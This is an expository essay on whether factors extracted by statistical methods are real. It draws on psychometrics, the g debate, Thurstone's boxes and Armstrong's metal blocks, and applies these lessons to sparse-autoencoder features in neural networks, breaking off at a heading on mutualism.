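# Are statistically discovered factors real? Lessons from psychology, medicine and genetics for concepts found inside neural networks

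## What a latent factor is and how statistical methods extract one

A latent factor is a variable that is not observed directly but inferred by a statistical procedure from patterns among observed variables. For example, psychologists give a few hundred people a battery of tests, notice that those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and compute a "general intelligence" score that accounts for much of this correlation. Geneticists infer ancestry components from DNA markers, medical researchers infer disease subtypes from blood tests or brain scans, and computer scientists infer topics from word counts. In recent years, researchers who study the insides of neural networks have begun to infer latent factors, which they call features, from the numbers a network computes.

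Researchers in all these fields work in much the same way. They measure many things, extract a simpler set of hidden variables, and name them. An extraction method is any statistical procedure for finding the hidden variables. A factor's label is the name or longer description that a person or a language model gives it.

Most of the disputes are about what people claim about a factor after naming it. Reification means treating a product of an extraction method as an existing thing or cause without evidence beyond the extraction itself. A psychologist who reports that one factor accounts for half the variation in twelve tests is describing the tests. If the psychologist adds that some children fail at school because they lack the factor, that is a causal claim, which the factor analysis does not support. Without other evidence, making that claim is reification, even if the claim turns out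 to be true.

### The factor model and its rotations

Factor analysis is among the oldest extraction methods, and the algebra of newer ones resembles it. Write one person's scores on p tests as a column x, with each test rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. The model is

x = Λf + e

Here f is a column of k factor scores for that person, with k much smaller than p. Λ (capital lambda) is a table with p rows and k columns. The entry in row i and column j is the loading of test i on factor j, the weight that links the two. The column e holds what remains of each test: its own peculiarities and measurement error. Suppose that the factors have variance one and do not correlate with one another, and that the remainders correlate neither with the factors nor among themselves. The model then predicts the whole table of correlations between tests:

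Σ = ΛΛ′ + Ψ

Σ (capital sigma) is the predicted table, Λ′ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped, and Ψ (psi) has the variances of the remainders on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two tests therefore correlate only through the factors they share. Their predicted correlation is the product of their loadings on each factor, added up across the factors. The software searches for a Λ and a Ψ that come close to reproducing the correlations measured in the sample. The equation treats the factor as a cause of the scores, which is an assumption. Models in which the factor summarizes the scores, or in which the tests influence one another, can fit the same correlations.

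Now take four tests and two factors, with two candidate sets of loadings, A and B.

| Test | A: factor 1 | A: factor 2 | B: factor 1 | B: factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| Reading | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.68 | −0.26 |
| Arithmetic | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Geometry | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Solution A looks like a verbal ability and a mathematical ability. Solution B looks like a general ability, on which every test loads between 0.56 and 0.70, plus a second factor on which the mathematical and verbal tests load with opposite signs. For vocabulary and arithmetic, A predicts a correlation of 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.16. B predicts 0.70 × 0.56 − 0.40 × 0.58, which is also 0.16. The other five correlations and the remainders also match exactly.

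They match because B is A with the axes turned by about 37 degrees. Each loading on B's first factor is 0.8 times the first A loading plus 0.6 times the second, and each loading on B's second factor is 0.8 times the second A loading minus 0.6 times the first. Any rotation can be written as a table R for which RR′ = I, where I is the table that changes nothing when multiplied. So (ΛR)(ΛR)′ = ΛRR′Λ′ = ΛΛ′, whatever the angle. Infinitely many sets of factors therefore reproduce the correlations equally well, which is called rotation indeterminacy. Testing more people does not help to choose between A and B, because a larger sample only makes the estimated correlations more precise, and A and B imply the same correlations.

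Louis Thurstone, a Chicago psychologist, developed factor analysis with several factors in the 1930s. He chose among rotations by looking for "simple structure", in which each factor has high loadings for its own group of tests and loadings near zero elsewhere. A meets this criterion better than B. Varimax, an algorithm that Henry Kaiser published in 1958, automates this kind of search.

### Clusters and sparse autoencoders

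Factor analysis gives each person a score on each factor, while clustering puts each person in a group. The k-means algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between people and their centres. A mixture model treats each person as coming from one of k populations, each with its own average and spread. Fitting the model estimates the size of each population and each person's probability of belonging to it. In both methods, the latent factor is group membership. William Revelle notes in his chapter on the Personality Project site that clustering can also group tests. K-means returns k groups even when the data form a single cloud with no separate clusters.

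A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of another network, meaning the numbers that the other network computes at some point while it processes an input. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common form. Write the activations as a column h of d numbers. An encoder turns h into a column z of m numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from z:

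h ≈ b + Dz

The column b is a constant offset, and each of the m columns of D is a direction in the space of activations. A feature is one of these directions together with its activation, the matching entry of z, and the full set of features is the dictionary. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise the average, over many inputs, of

‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. Ω(z) is a penalty that grows as z becomes less sparse, commonly the sum of the absolute values of z's entries. The number λ, which is unrelated to the loadings in Λ, sets how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for a sparser z.

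D plays the role of Λ in the factor model, and z plays the role of f. But a factor analyst wants fewer factors than tests, whereas an SAE usually has many more features than the activations have coordinates. Such a dictionary is called overcomplete, and by itself this makes the indeterminacy worse, because many different z can reconstruct the same h. The sparsity penalty reduces the indeterminacy. Suppose one feature of a perpendicular pair accounts for an activation by itself, so that its code is (1, 0). If we rotate the pair by about 37 degrees, the code becomes (0.8, 0.6). The reconstruction is the same, but the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.4, so the SAE is penalized for a rotation that would make no difference in the factor model.

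All of these methods look for a short description that reproduces the data well, whether that description is a few factors, k centres or a handful of active features. None of their criteria for a good solution depends on whether the factors exist. Lamsiyah and colleagues note in their survey that an SAE's objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a specified hidden structure is a separate outcome. Researchers can measure recovery on synthetic data, where they have built in the true features. In one such experiment in the survey, an SAE that kept 20 active entries per input recovered 98.4 per cent of the 128 true features. With 50 entries allowed, recovery fell to 23.4 per cent, although allowing more entries can only make the data easier to reconstruct. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, adds that even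 exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary does not guarantee that the entries of z match the true hidden variables.

### Identifiability

A model is identifiable if no two settings of its hidden quantities predict exactly the same data. Given unlimited data, an identifiable model has one best setting, but the factor model with bell-curve (Gaussian) factors has infinitely many. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) relates this to the difference between generating data and understanding it. A model can match the distribution of the data and produce convincing new examples even when the data don't determine its internal variables.

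Further assumptions can restore a unique answer if a rotation would break them. One such assumption, about the loadings, is that every factor has at least two "anchor" variables, which depend on that factor and no other. A rotation would make each anchor depend on several factors, so only one orientation satisfies the assumption.

Another kind concerns the distribution of the factors. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, start from James Clerk Maxwell's nineteenth-century theorem that, among independent variables, only Gaussian ones can have a joint distribution that stays the same under every rotation. If two independent Gaussian factors of equal spread are plotted against each other, the cloud of points is round. If the factors have heavier tails, with most values near zero and a few far out, the cloud has streaks along the true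 axes, which varimax can find. Rohe and Zeng prove that principal components followed by varimax recover independent heavy-tailed factors, and that any factor that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time is heavy-tailed enough. Textbooks had long repeated a 1956 proof that all rotations fit equally well, but that proof assumes Gaussian factors. Rohe and Zeng interpret Thurstone's search for simple structure as an informal check that the factors were heavy-tailed.

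How much this helps depends on the subject. If mental abilities follow bell curves, the distribution of the factors can't help choose a rotation, so the choice has to rest on the pattern of loadings. SAEs are used in the hope that most of a network's own variables are inactive on any given input. If so, sparsity is a true and useful assumption. If not, the sparsity penalty will still favour a sparse description.

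An identifiable factor may also have no clear meaning. Moran and Aragam describe a traditional constraint under which the first test depends only on the first factor, the second test on the first two factors, and so on. No rotation preserves this pattern, so the factors are unique. But the order of the tests is arbitrary, and a different order gives different factors. Even when the assumptions are true, the mathematics gives only a column of numbers. There may be no short description that fits those numbers, and if one seems to fit, researchers still have to test it.

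### Boxes and blocks

In 1940 Thurstone tried factor analysis on objects whose hidden variables he knew. He made up 20 boxes, each with a length, width and height, and calculated 20 "test scores" for each box. R Documentation's *Factor Pattern and Factor Correlations for Thurstone's 20 hypothetical box attributes* lists the scores, which include squares, logarithms and exponentials of single dimensions, products such as length times width, diagonals, perimeters and the volume. Thurstone (1944), in *Second-Order Factors*, recalls that he analysed the correlations as if he knew nothing about what each score measured. The analysis produced three factors, which after rotation to simple structure were the length, width and height of the boxes.

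The three factors correlated with one another, since a box that is large in one direction tends to be large in the others, and those correlations yield a further factor, size. Thurstone noted that volume and two ratios, x/y and x/z, would describe the same boxes equally well. In a second demonstration he measured 32 trapezoids in 16 ways and recovered the four lengths he had used to draw them, again with a size factor on top. The size factor appeared because he had picked the lengths so that extreme shapes were rare. He explained that lengths picked at random would have produced no size factor. An analyst who reran the study on those 32 trapezoids would get the size factor every time because of how Thurstone had chosen them.

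Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, set up a similar test and got a much worse result. Tom Swift, a fictional operations researcher who knows factor analysis but no geometry or metallurgy, has to classify 63 rectangular metal blocks. Armstrong created seven blocks from each of nine metals and gave them random whole-number dimensions, with thickness never exceeding width and width never exceeding length. Swift has 11 measurements of each block. Five (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound) contain all the information, and the other six can be calculated from them by addition and multiplication.

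Swift follows the conventions of the time. He extracts principal components, which are weighted sums of the measurements, and keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning those that account for more variance than a single measurement does. He then rotates them so that they stay uncorrelated and reads only the loadings above 0.70. This leaves three factors, which "explain" 90.7 per cent of the variance:

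- "Compactness" has high loadings for thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight and total edge length.
- "Intensity" combines density with cost per pound.
- "Shortness" combines length, the internal diagonal and the cross-sectional area.

Every measurement belongs to exactly one factor, so by the usual signs the analysis went well. Armstrong suspected that metallurgy would have progressed much more slowly if it had been built on compactness and shortness. When Swift keeps four factors, he gets thickness, intensity, length and width, which are closer to the truth, but without a prior theory he has no reason to prefer them. He then adds nine physical properties, such as hardness and melting point, and obtains five factors, which he names, with much difficulty, Impressiveness, Cohesiveness, Intensity, Transference and Length. They explain almost 90 per cent of the variance. Armstrong concluded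 that factor analysis can help to evaluate a theory stated beforehand, and that without one there is nothing to judge the factors by.

In *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, Preacher and MacCallum (2003) blame Swift and count six faults in his procedure. One is that he used principal components, which mix what the measurements share with what is unique to each. An encyclopedia entry, *Factor Analysis* (2004), describes such components as artifacts of the particular set of variables, whereas common factors, the f of the model above, can correspond to something that exists in its own right. Swift also insisted on uncorrelated factors, but when Preacher and MacCallum simulated 10,000 blocks by Armstrong's rules, the correlations among the three dimensions ranged from 0.22 to 0.60.

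They then reanalysed a reconstruction of the data, using common factor analysis and a rotation that lets factors correlate. They chose the number of factors partly by parallel analysis, which compares the results with those from random numbers. The random numbers are a null model, meaning data built to lack the structure being looked for. The reanalysis produced four factors: thickness, width, length, and one that combined density and cost.

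This is a far better answer than compactness and shortness, but it is one factor short of Armstrong's five. Preacher and MacCallum defend merging density and cost into one factor because the two go together in these data, though the data cover nine metals, including gold, and the two might not go together in another shipment. Preacher and MacCallum also settled on four factors partly because that solution was the easiest to interpret, and they made that judgment knowing what the blocks were.

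The choice of measurements also mattered. Thurstone's 1940 battery had three scores for each dimension that depended on that dimension alone (such as x², log x and the exponential of x), much as the anchor condition requires, while Armstrong's had only one. Thurstone's second box study, from 1947, used thirty real boxes and 26 scores, and again only one score per dimension depended on that dimension alone: the length, width or height itself. For that set, the worked example in R Documentation's *Correlation matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes* first runs plain varimax and then adds a special weighting of the scores "to reveal the underlying factor structure". An analyst who does not already know the hidden variables cannot tell directly which kind of battery they have.

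Swift's factors could have been checked with a ruler and a set of scales. There is no such simple check for factors found in intelligence, depression or the activations of a language model, yet researchers in several of these fields have confirmed some factors and discarded others. The question in each case is what evidence, beyond good fit and a plausible name, allowed them to do so.

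## What it would take for an extracted factor to be real

Psychologists have argued about this since at least the 1940s, when many of them distrusted any talk of unobserved causes. In 1948 Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl separated two meanings of words like "hunger". Hunger can be an intervening variable, which is shorthand for something observable, such as the hours since an animal last ate, or a hypothetical construct, which is an unobserved state of the animal, such as its tissues' need for food. The encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl* quotes a description of hypothetical constructs as "not wholly reducible to empirical terms" and adds that they have "surplus meaning". Because of this surplus, we can be wrong about an animal's need for food even when we know how long ago it ate, since an animal that has been running hard may need food sooner than one that has been resting.

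A factor can be an intervening variable, such as a weighted sum of test scores, which anyone with the scores can compute. It can also be a hypothetical construct, something in the test-takers that produces their scores.

### Networks of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how a researcher could justify the surplus meaning. In their view, defining a construct means stating the laws in which it occurs. Some laws link the construct to other constructs, and at least some must link it to observations. Together, these laws form a nomological network. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence from the network supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

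Their main example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But suppose a psychologist proposes that X measures proneness to anxiety, and a critic replies that it measures academic ambition. More correlations help to decide between them. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, though it should correlate with both if it measured ambition. These near-zero correlations matter because the first three might have appeared under several interpretations.

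A construct can also come to be trusted over the observations that first gave it meaning. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold. The readings then turned out to be more regular than the feelings. For instance, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. People now trust a thermometer even when the room feels warmer than the reading.

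Cronbach and Meehl applied the same standard to factors. They wrote that anyone who regards factors as "real dimensions", rather than as a convenient frame of reference, takes on a "substantial burden of proof". But a failed prediction does not show whether the test, the theory or the other measure is at fault, so a psychologist can blame any of them. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology works with "crude, half-explicit formulations", which leave plenty of room for such explanations, though they held that a claim could not survive repeated negative results.

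### Agreement between methods

Many of the correlations in a network may come from the way people were tested. For example, some people choose high numbers on any questionnaire about their troubles, which alone would make two questionnaires correlate. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is a small one with invented figures. The diagonal entries are reliabilities, meaning each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself.

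| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Irritability, questionnaire | Anxiety, friends' rating | Irritability, friends' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.88) | | | |
| Irritability, questionnaire | 0.62 | (0.86) | | |
| Anxiety, friends' rating | 0.35 | 0.24 | (0.80) | |
| Irritability, friends' rating | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.58 | (0.78) |

The convergent evidence is the correlation between different methods measuring the same trait, which is modest but well above zero, at 0.35 for anxiety and 0.30 for irritability. For discriminant evidence, these correlations should exceed those between different traits. They exceed the 0.22 and 0.24 found when both the trait and the method differ, but fall far below the 0.62 and 0.58 found when the traits differ and the method is the same. These scores depend more on who fills in the form than on which trait the form is about. If the 0.62 and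 0.58 had both been 0.25, the same modest correlations between methods would have passed the discriminant test.

A factor analysis of these four scores would tend to produce one factor for the questionnaires and another for the friends' ratings. Both would reappear in new samples, because the habits behind them are stable. Replication with the same instruments therefore can't expose this kind of error, but a second method can. But the second method is useful only to the extent that it differs from the first. If friends base their ratings on what a person tells them about himself, their ratings partly repeat his questionnaire answers.

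### The realist account

Measures can agree without measuring the same thing. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the example of thunder and lightning. Records of the two would match almost perfectly, because electrical discharges cause both, but a thunder detector does not measure lightning. The paper proposes a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Under this definition, correlations and networks are evidence about validity, but they are not what makes a test valid.

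In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued that anyone who uses a factor model to measure something is already committed to realism. Suppose a model estimates that John is more intelligent than Jane. The theory of the model allows for this ranking to be mistaken, and can give the probability of a mistake. But they argued that the ranking can be mistaken only if there is a true ranking. They also considered the view that a latent variable is just a weighted sum of particular items. On that view, items a and b define one variable and items b and c define another, so it makes no sense to ask whether all three measure the same thing, although psychologists fit factor models largely to answer that question.

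This argument concerns what users of the model assume, which may be false. Borsboom and colleagues describe a 1978 demonstration in which the researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test items. The data perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard model for right-or-wrong items, though nobody would propose a coin-tossing ability.

### Reflective and formative models

In a reflective model, the latent factor causes the observed scores, as the temperature of a room causes the readings on the thermometers in it. Heating the room raises every reading, but closing a hand around one bulb raises only that reading and leaves the room no warmer. The thermometers are also exchangeable, because replacing a mercury thermometer with an electronic one changes the precision of the measurement but not the thing measured.

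In a formative model, the construct is a summary calculated from the observed scores. The usual example is socioeconomic status, calculated from income, education and neighbourhood. If a woman gets a pay rise, her status rises at once, in proportion to the weight the formula gives income, while her education stays the same. Nothing can raise her status without changing at least one ingredient, whereas heating a room raises the thermometers' readings without changing how they work. The ingredients also don't have to correlate, though the readings of good thermometers in the same room do. If a researcher replaces neighbourhood with parents' occupation, the result is a different index.

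Since both kinds of model can fit the same correlations, the way to tell them apart is to see what happens when something changes.

The title of a 2007 article by Howell, Breivik and Wilcox, *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?*, raises the main objection to formative constructs. A thing has to exist before anyone can measure it, but an index doesn't exist until someone chooses its components. The weights are also a problem, because a researcher who picks them to predict health will probably get different weights from one who picks them to predict voting, and both will call the result socioeconomic status.

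In reply, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, largely give up the word "measurement" but defend intelligence testing. The Dow Jones index does not cause economic growth, but it is still a useful summary. People can choose between indexes on practical grounds, mainly by how well they predict. Van der Maas and colleagues argue that IQ would be an index of this kind if the mutualism model is right. In this network model, different abilities help one another develop.

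Researchers also ask how an index affects people, such as whether low status damages health. VanderWeele's *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* interprets such questions using a hypothetical trial that assigns each person a high or low score, then randomly gives them one of the sets of circumstances found among similar people with that score. Researchers can estimate the result from ordinary survey data if they have enough information about confounding variables. Nobody could run this trial, and its result would not tell a government whether to spend money on wages or schools. But the estimate has a definite meaning, even if no single thing called status acts on health. This seems a good answer to the charge that formative constructs are useless, though it means accepting that they are not pre-existing quantities to be measured.

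### Differences between people and processes within a person

Even a correct reflective model may not describe what goes on inside anyone. Most factor analyses use one set of scores from each of many people, so they describe differences between people. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein taking an intelligence test in which he has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Intelligence is not one of these steps. "Einstein scored higher than John because he is more intelligent" may be true of the difference between the two people, but it doesn't follow that a quantity called intelligence produced Einstein's answer.

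A change in one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller man. A thermometer also works by the same process whether the reading is high or low. But two equally intelligent people may fail a test item for different reasons, one because he forgets the pattern and the other because he can't picture a rotation.

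Simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, described by Borsboom and colleagues, show how much the factor structure across people can differ from the structure within each person. The simulated people had different internal structures. One person's scores varied over time along one factor, another's along two, and so on. When the researchers analysed everyone's scores from a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, even when most of the people had some other structure. To learn the structure within a person, a psychologist has to measure that person repeatedly. SAE features, by contrast, already come from variation within one system, because they are extracted from a single network's responses to many inputs.

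A factor may therefore be a real difference between people without being a part of each person. In *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, Hood (2008) views general intelligence this way, as a relation between individuals rather than a cause inside them. Some single property of the brain may still explain the differences, but the factor model does not provide evidence for one.

### Testing a factor against an outcome

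VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, found that the realist account has a consequence researchers can check, even though nobody observes the factor. They call a one-factor model "structural" if causes affect the answers to the items only through the factor, and neither the answers nor whatever is peculiar to each of them affects later outcomes.

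With a single factor, the factor model for item i is x<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>f + e<sub>i</sub>, where e<sub>i</sub> averages zero. Let Z be any other variable, such as whether a person dies within four years. If Z and the items are related only through f, then

E(x<sub>i</sub> | Z) = λ<sub>i</sub>E(f | Z)

E(x<sub>i</sub> | Z = 1) − E(x<sub>i</sub> | Z = 0) = λ<sub>i</sub>[E(f | Z = 1) − E(f | Z = 0)]

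E(x<sub>i</sub> | Z) is the average answer to item i among people with a given value of Z. The quantity in square brackets is the same for every item, so the gap between the two groups on each item must be proportional to that item's loading.

Suppose three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and survivors are on average 0.5 higher on the factor than people who die. Survivors should then score higher on the items by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If the third gap is 0.06 instead, dividing each gap by its loading gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. No single difference in the factor could produce all three gaps, even if a one-factor model fits the correlations among the items perfectly.

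The factor does not have to cause Z. Poverty might make people less satisfied and also shorten their lives, but the proportions would still hold if poverty affected the answers only through the factor. By the same reasoning, if a randomized treatment changes one item but not another, and both have non-zero loadings, the structural model is false.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tried the test on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire whose original article has tens of thousands of citations. One factor fits the scale well by the usual standards. In a large American survey, Kim and colleagues found that people in the top third of total scores were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as those in the bottom third, after adjusting for many other differences. When the items were analyzed separately, the corresponding figure was between 0.72 and 0.85 for four of them.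 For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", it was 0.98, or practically no association.

These figures are only suggestive, because a low loading could by itself give an item a weak association with death. The formal test accounts for the loadings. With 12,135 people, it gave a statistic of 57.25. If a structural model were correct, the statistic would exceed 9.5 only one time in twenty. This test assumes that the remainders e<sub>i</sub> are independent of one another. A second version drops this assumption but needs a Z with at least three values, so VanderWeele and Vansteelandt combined death with earlier exercise to make four groups. This version also rejected the structural model.

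A sample this large can reveal departures too small to matter, but the difference between the fifth item and the others looks big enough to affect how people use the scale. These data give no reason to expect that reducing regret would lengthen lives. The scale may still be a good summary of how satisfied people are, despite the rejection. The rejection also doesn't identify the right model, since the items might have separate effects or there might be several factors. A structural factor has to pass the test with every outcome and every treatment, so passing once wouldn't prove much. For example, dropping the fifth item might restore the proportions for mortality but leave them wrong for some other outcome.

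### When the number of factors misleads

A single factor can also appear where there are two causes. VanderWeele and Batty (2023), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, consider two factors that affect each other over time. Call them anxiety (a) and depression (d). In one of their simulations, the values at each step depend on the values a step earlier:

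new a = 0.8a + 0.35d + random shock

new d = 0.35a + 0.8d + random shock

Subtracting one line from the other shows that, apart from the shocks, the difference between a person's anxiety and depression shrinks to 0.45 of its size at every step. Their sum grows by 15 per cent per step. After a few steps the two are nearly equal, so someone high on one is high on the other.

The simulation had 1,000 people and six items, three for each factor. At the start, a test overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis that one factor was enough. After three steps the p-value was 0.004, and after five it was 0.57, so the data no longer gave any reason to posit a second factor. Across a range of settings, the factors took between about two and ten steps on average to merge. VanderWeele and Batty also prove more generally that if the process settles down and the random shocks die away fast enough, two factors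 stay distinct only when neither affects the other.

The condition about shocks is restrictive. It may fit people whose lives have become stable by middle age, but it fits others less well. The merger can also be slow. One simulated data set, with 3,000 people and slowly fading shocks, still showed two factors after 40 steps. A step has no fixed length, so the simulations don't show how many months or years the merger would take.

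Still, the result weakens the inference that a questionnaire with one dominant factor measures only one thing. Factor analyses of anxiety and depression questionnaires have often found one dominant factor, and some researchers concluded that the questionnaires measure only general distress. But studies that follow people over time find that anxiety makes later depression more likely, and vice versa. Two distinct conditions that each make the other more likely could produce the same result in a survey taken at one time.

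Measuring people more than once may help show whether a factor is real. VanderWeele and Batty looked at 1,209 employees who answered questions about happiness and purpose in life in two successive years. In the second year's data, all six items had loadings above 0.3 on both factors. Among employees who began with high happiness and low purpose, the happiness and purpose items separated much better. This is weak evidence about causes, because restricting the range of both earlier scores would tend to lower the correlation between happiness and purpose anyway.

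Factor analysis can also find two factors when a single variable produced the data. In another simulation, VanderWeele generated six items from one variable, but made three of them insensitive to differences at its low end and three insensitive at its high end. The analysis firmly rejected a one-factor model and accepted a two-factor model. He suspects that something similar happens with a well-known optimism questionnaire, which has three positively worded items and three negatively worded ones. Analyses regularly find two factors, and some psychologists have taken optimism and pessimism to be independent traits. But someone who strongly disagrees that things never go their way may be mildly hopeful or wildly optimistic, and the negative items don't distinguish between the two.

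## The general factor of intelligence

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and neither side in the dispute about general intelligence denies it. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog essay that defends general intelligence, gives the example of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, whose 29 subtests all correlate positively with one another. The correlations range from 0.046, between a word-memory test and a visual one, to 0.728, between two mathematical tests.

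In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman inferred that such correlations have a single cause, which came to be called g. On his theory, a pupil's grade in a subject such as English or mathematics is the sum of chance, an ability used only in that subject, and g, which contributes to every subject. This is the factor model with one factor, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on g.

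Data can contradict this theory. Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Under the theory, tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56 and tests 3 and 4 at 0.30, and the product of these correlations is 0.168. The other two ways of pairing the tests give 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, which both equal 0.168 too. Most sets of positive correlations don't have this property. Spearman's approximately did, but the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that larger and more varied batteries of tests did not. He doubts that anyone still defends the one-factor theory.

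Psychologists responded by adding factors. John Carroll's analysis of the Woodcock-Johnson data has ten: g and nine narrower abilities. The g factor accounts for 59 per cent of the variance that the ten factors explain together. Most people who defend g today mean a factor like this one, at the top of a hierarchy of abilities.

### Gould's charge of reification

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He blamed the misuse of mental tests mainly on two fallacies, hereditarianism and reification. His argument that psychologists had reified g relied heavily on rotation indeterminacy. He saw no reason to believe in a general factor if rotating the axes replaces it with a verbal factor and a mathematical one.

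But rotating the axes doesn't change the positive correlations between the tests. If an analyst allows the verbal and mathematical factors to correlate, the correlation is usually positive, and a factor analysis of those factors produces g again, much as Thurstone got a size factor from his box dimensions. Thurstone eventually accepted that a hierarchy with g at the top might describe intelligence best.

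Arthur Jensen, the leading modern defender of g, and Li-Jen Weng answered the charge of reification in 1994. They wrote that g doesn't have to be a "thing" to be real in the scientific sense, and compared it to mass, force and gravitation. Carroll wrote in 1995 that Gould's view "stands factor analysis on its head".

The comparison with physics is fair, but it sets a high standard for g. Physicists believe in mass because it appears in many laws that they have tested in different ways. Comparable support for g has to come from evidence other than the correlations it was derived from. Jensen accepted this, and many of the nearly 700 pages of his 1998 book, *The g Factor*, are about genetics, brain physiology, reaction times and practical prediction. So the charge of reification holds against anyone who infers a cause from the factor analysis alone, but Jensen's case has to be judged on the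 other evidence.

### Thomson's sampling model

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed how Spearman's pattern could arise without a common cause. He supposed that the mind has very many independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on some of them. On this account, two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same bonds. *A Gaggle of g's*, an article on the dispute between Thomson and Spearman, explains that Thomson never committed himself to a physical account of the bonds. He accepted factor analysis as a description and doubted only the causal claims based on it.

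If each score is the sum of independent abilities with equal variance, the correlation between two tests is

r = (number of abilities they share) / √(number in test 1 × number in test 2)

Suppose one test uses 100 abilities, another uses 64, and they share 40. Their correlation is 40/√(100 × 64), or 0.5, even though no single ability matters much to either test.

Shalizi simulated a version with 11 tests, the number in a widely used Wechsler intelligence scale. Each test drew a random number of abilities from a common pool of 500, plus up to 500 more that no other test used. The 2,766 abilities were all independent of one another, and only three went into all 11 tests. He gave 1,000 imaginary people random values on each ability, added up the abilities in each test with a little noise to get their scores, and ran a standard factor analysis.

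One factor described 47.8 per cent of the variance, with loadings from 0.416 to 0.955. A test of whether one factor was enough gave a p-value of 0.709, so there was no reason to add a second. The share of variance in this run was higher than the average of 29 per cent across a thousand repetitions with new random draws.

We can work out why the simulation imitates g so well. If test 1 uses s₁ of the 500 shared abilities and test 2 uses s₂, they will have about s₁s₂/500 in common. Write n₁ and n₂ for the total number of abilities each test uses. The correlation is then about

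[s₁ / √(500n₁)] × [s₂ / √(500n₂)]

This is a product of one number for each test, which is just what Spearman's theory requires. Those numbers are close to the loadings that Shalizi's software found:

| Test | Shared abilities | All abilities | Loading from the formula | Loading found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 478 | 506 | 0.95 | 0.955 |
| 4 | 154 | 232 | 0.45 | 0.465 |
| 6 | 405 | 431 | 0.87 | 0.859 |
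| 8 | 278 | 751 | 0.45 | 0.431 |

A high loading in this model therefore means that a test draws on a large part of the pool and on little else.

Shalizi does not offer his simulation as a realistic picture of the mind. He points out that it produces too strong a g, because his simulated data passed a one-factor test that real test batteries fail. He also does not claim to have shown that g doesn't exist. He compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may show the right time but gives no evidence of what time it is.

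Jensen and Hans Eysenck had raised three objections to sampling. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should need few abilities. Some tests that look unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, correlate highly, but repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. And brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the others, although the harm should spread if the samples overlap. The third objection is more serious than the first two, which assume that we can tell from a test's appearance how many abilities it uses and which ones.

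Spearman's ally J. C. M. Garnett answered differently, *A Gaggle of g's* relates, arguing in 1920 that anyone can rewrite a factor theory in terms of many other variables. That is true, but it counts equally against g, since anyone can also rewrite Thomson's bonds as a factor. In a later note, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking beyond correlations, though only as an idea for a test. A model with a few factors confines people's expected scores to a flat surface with few dimensions, while a model with thousands of abilities apparently does not.

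### Mutualism

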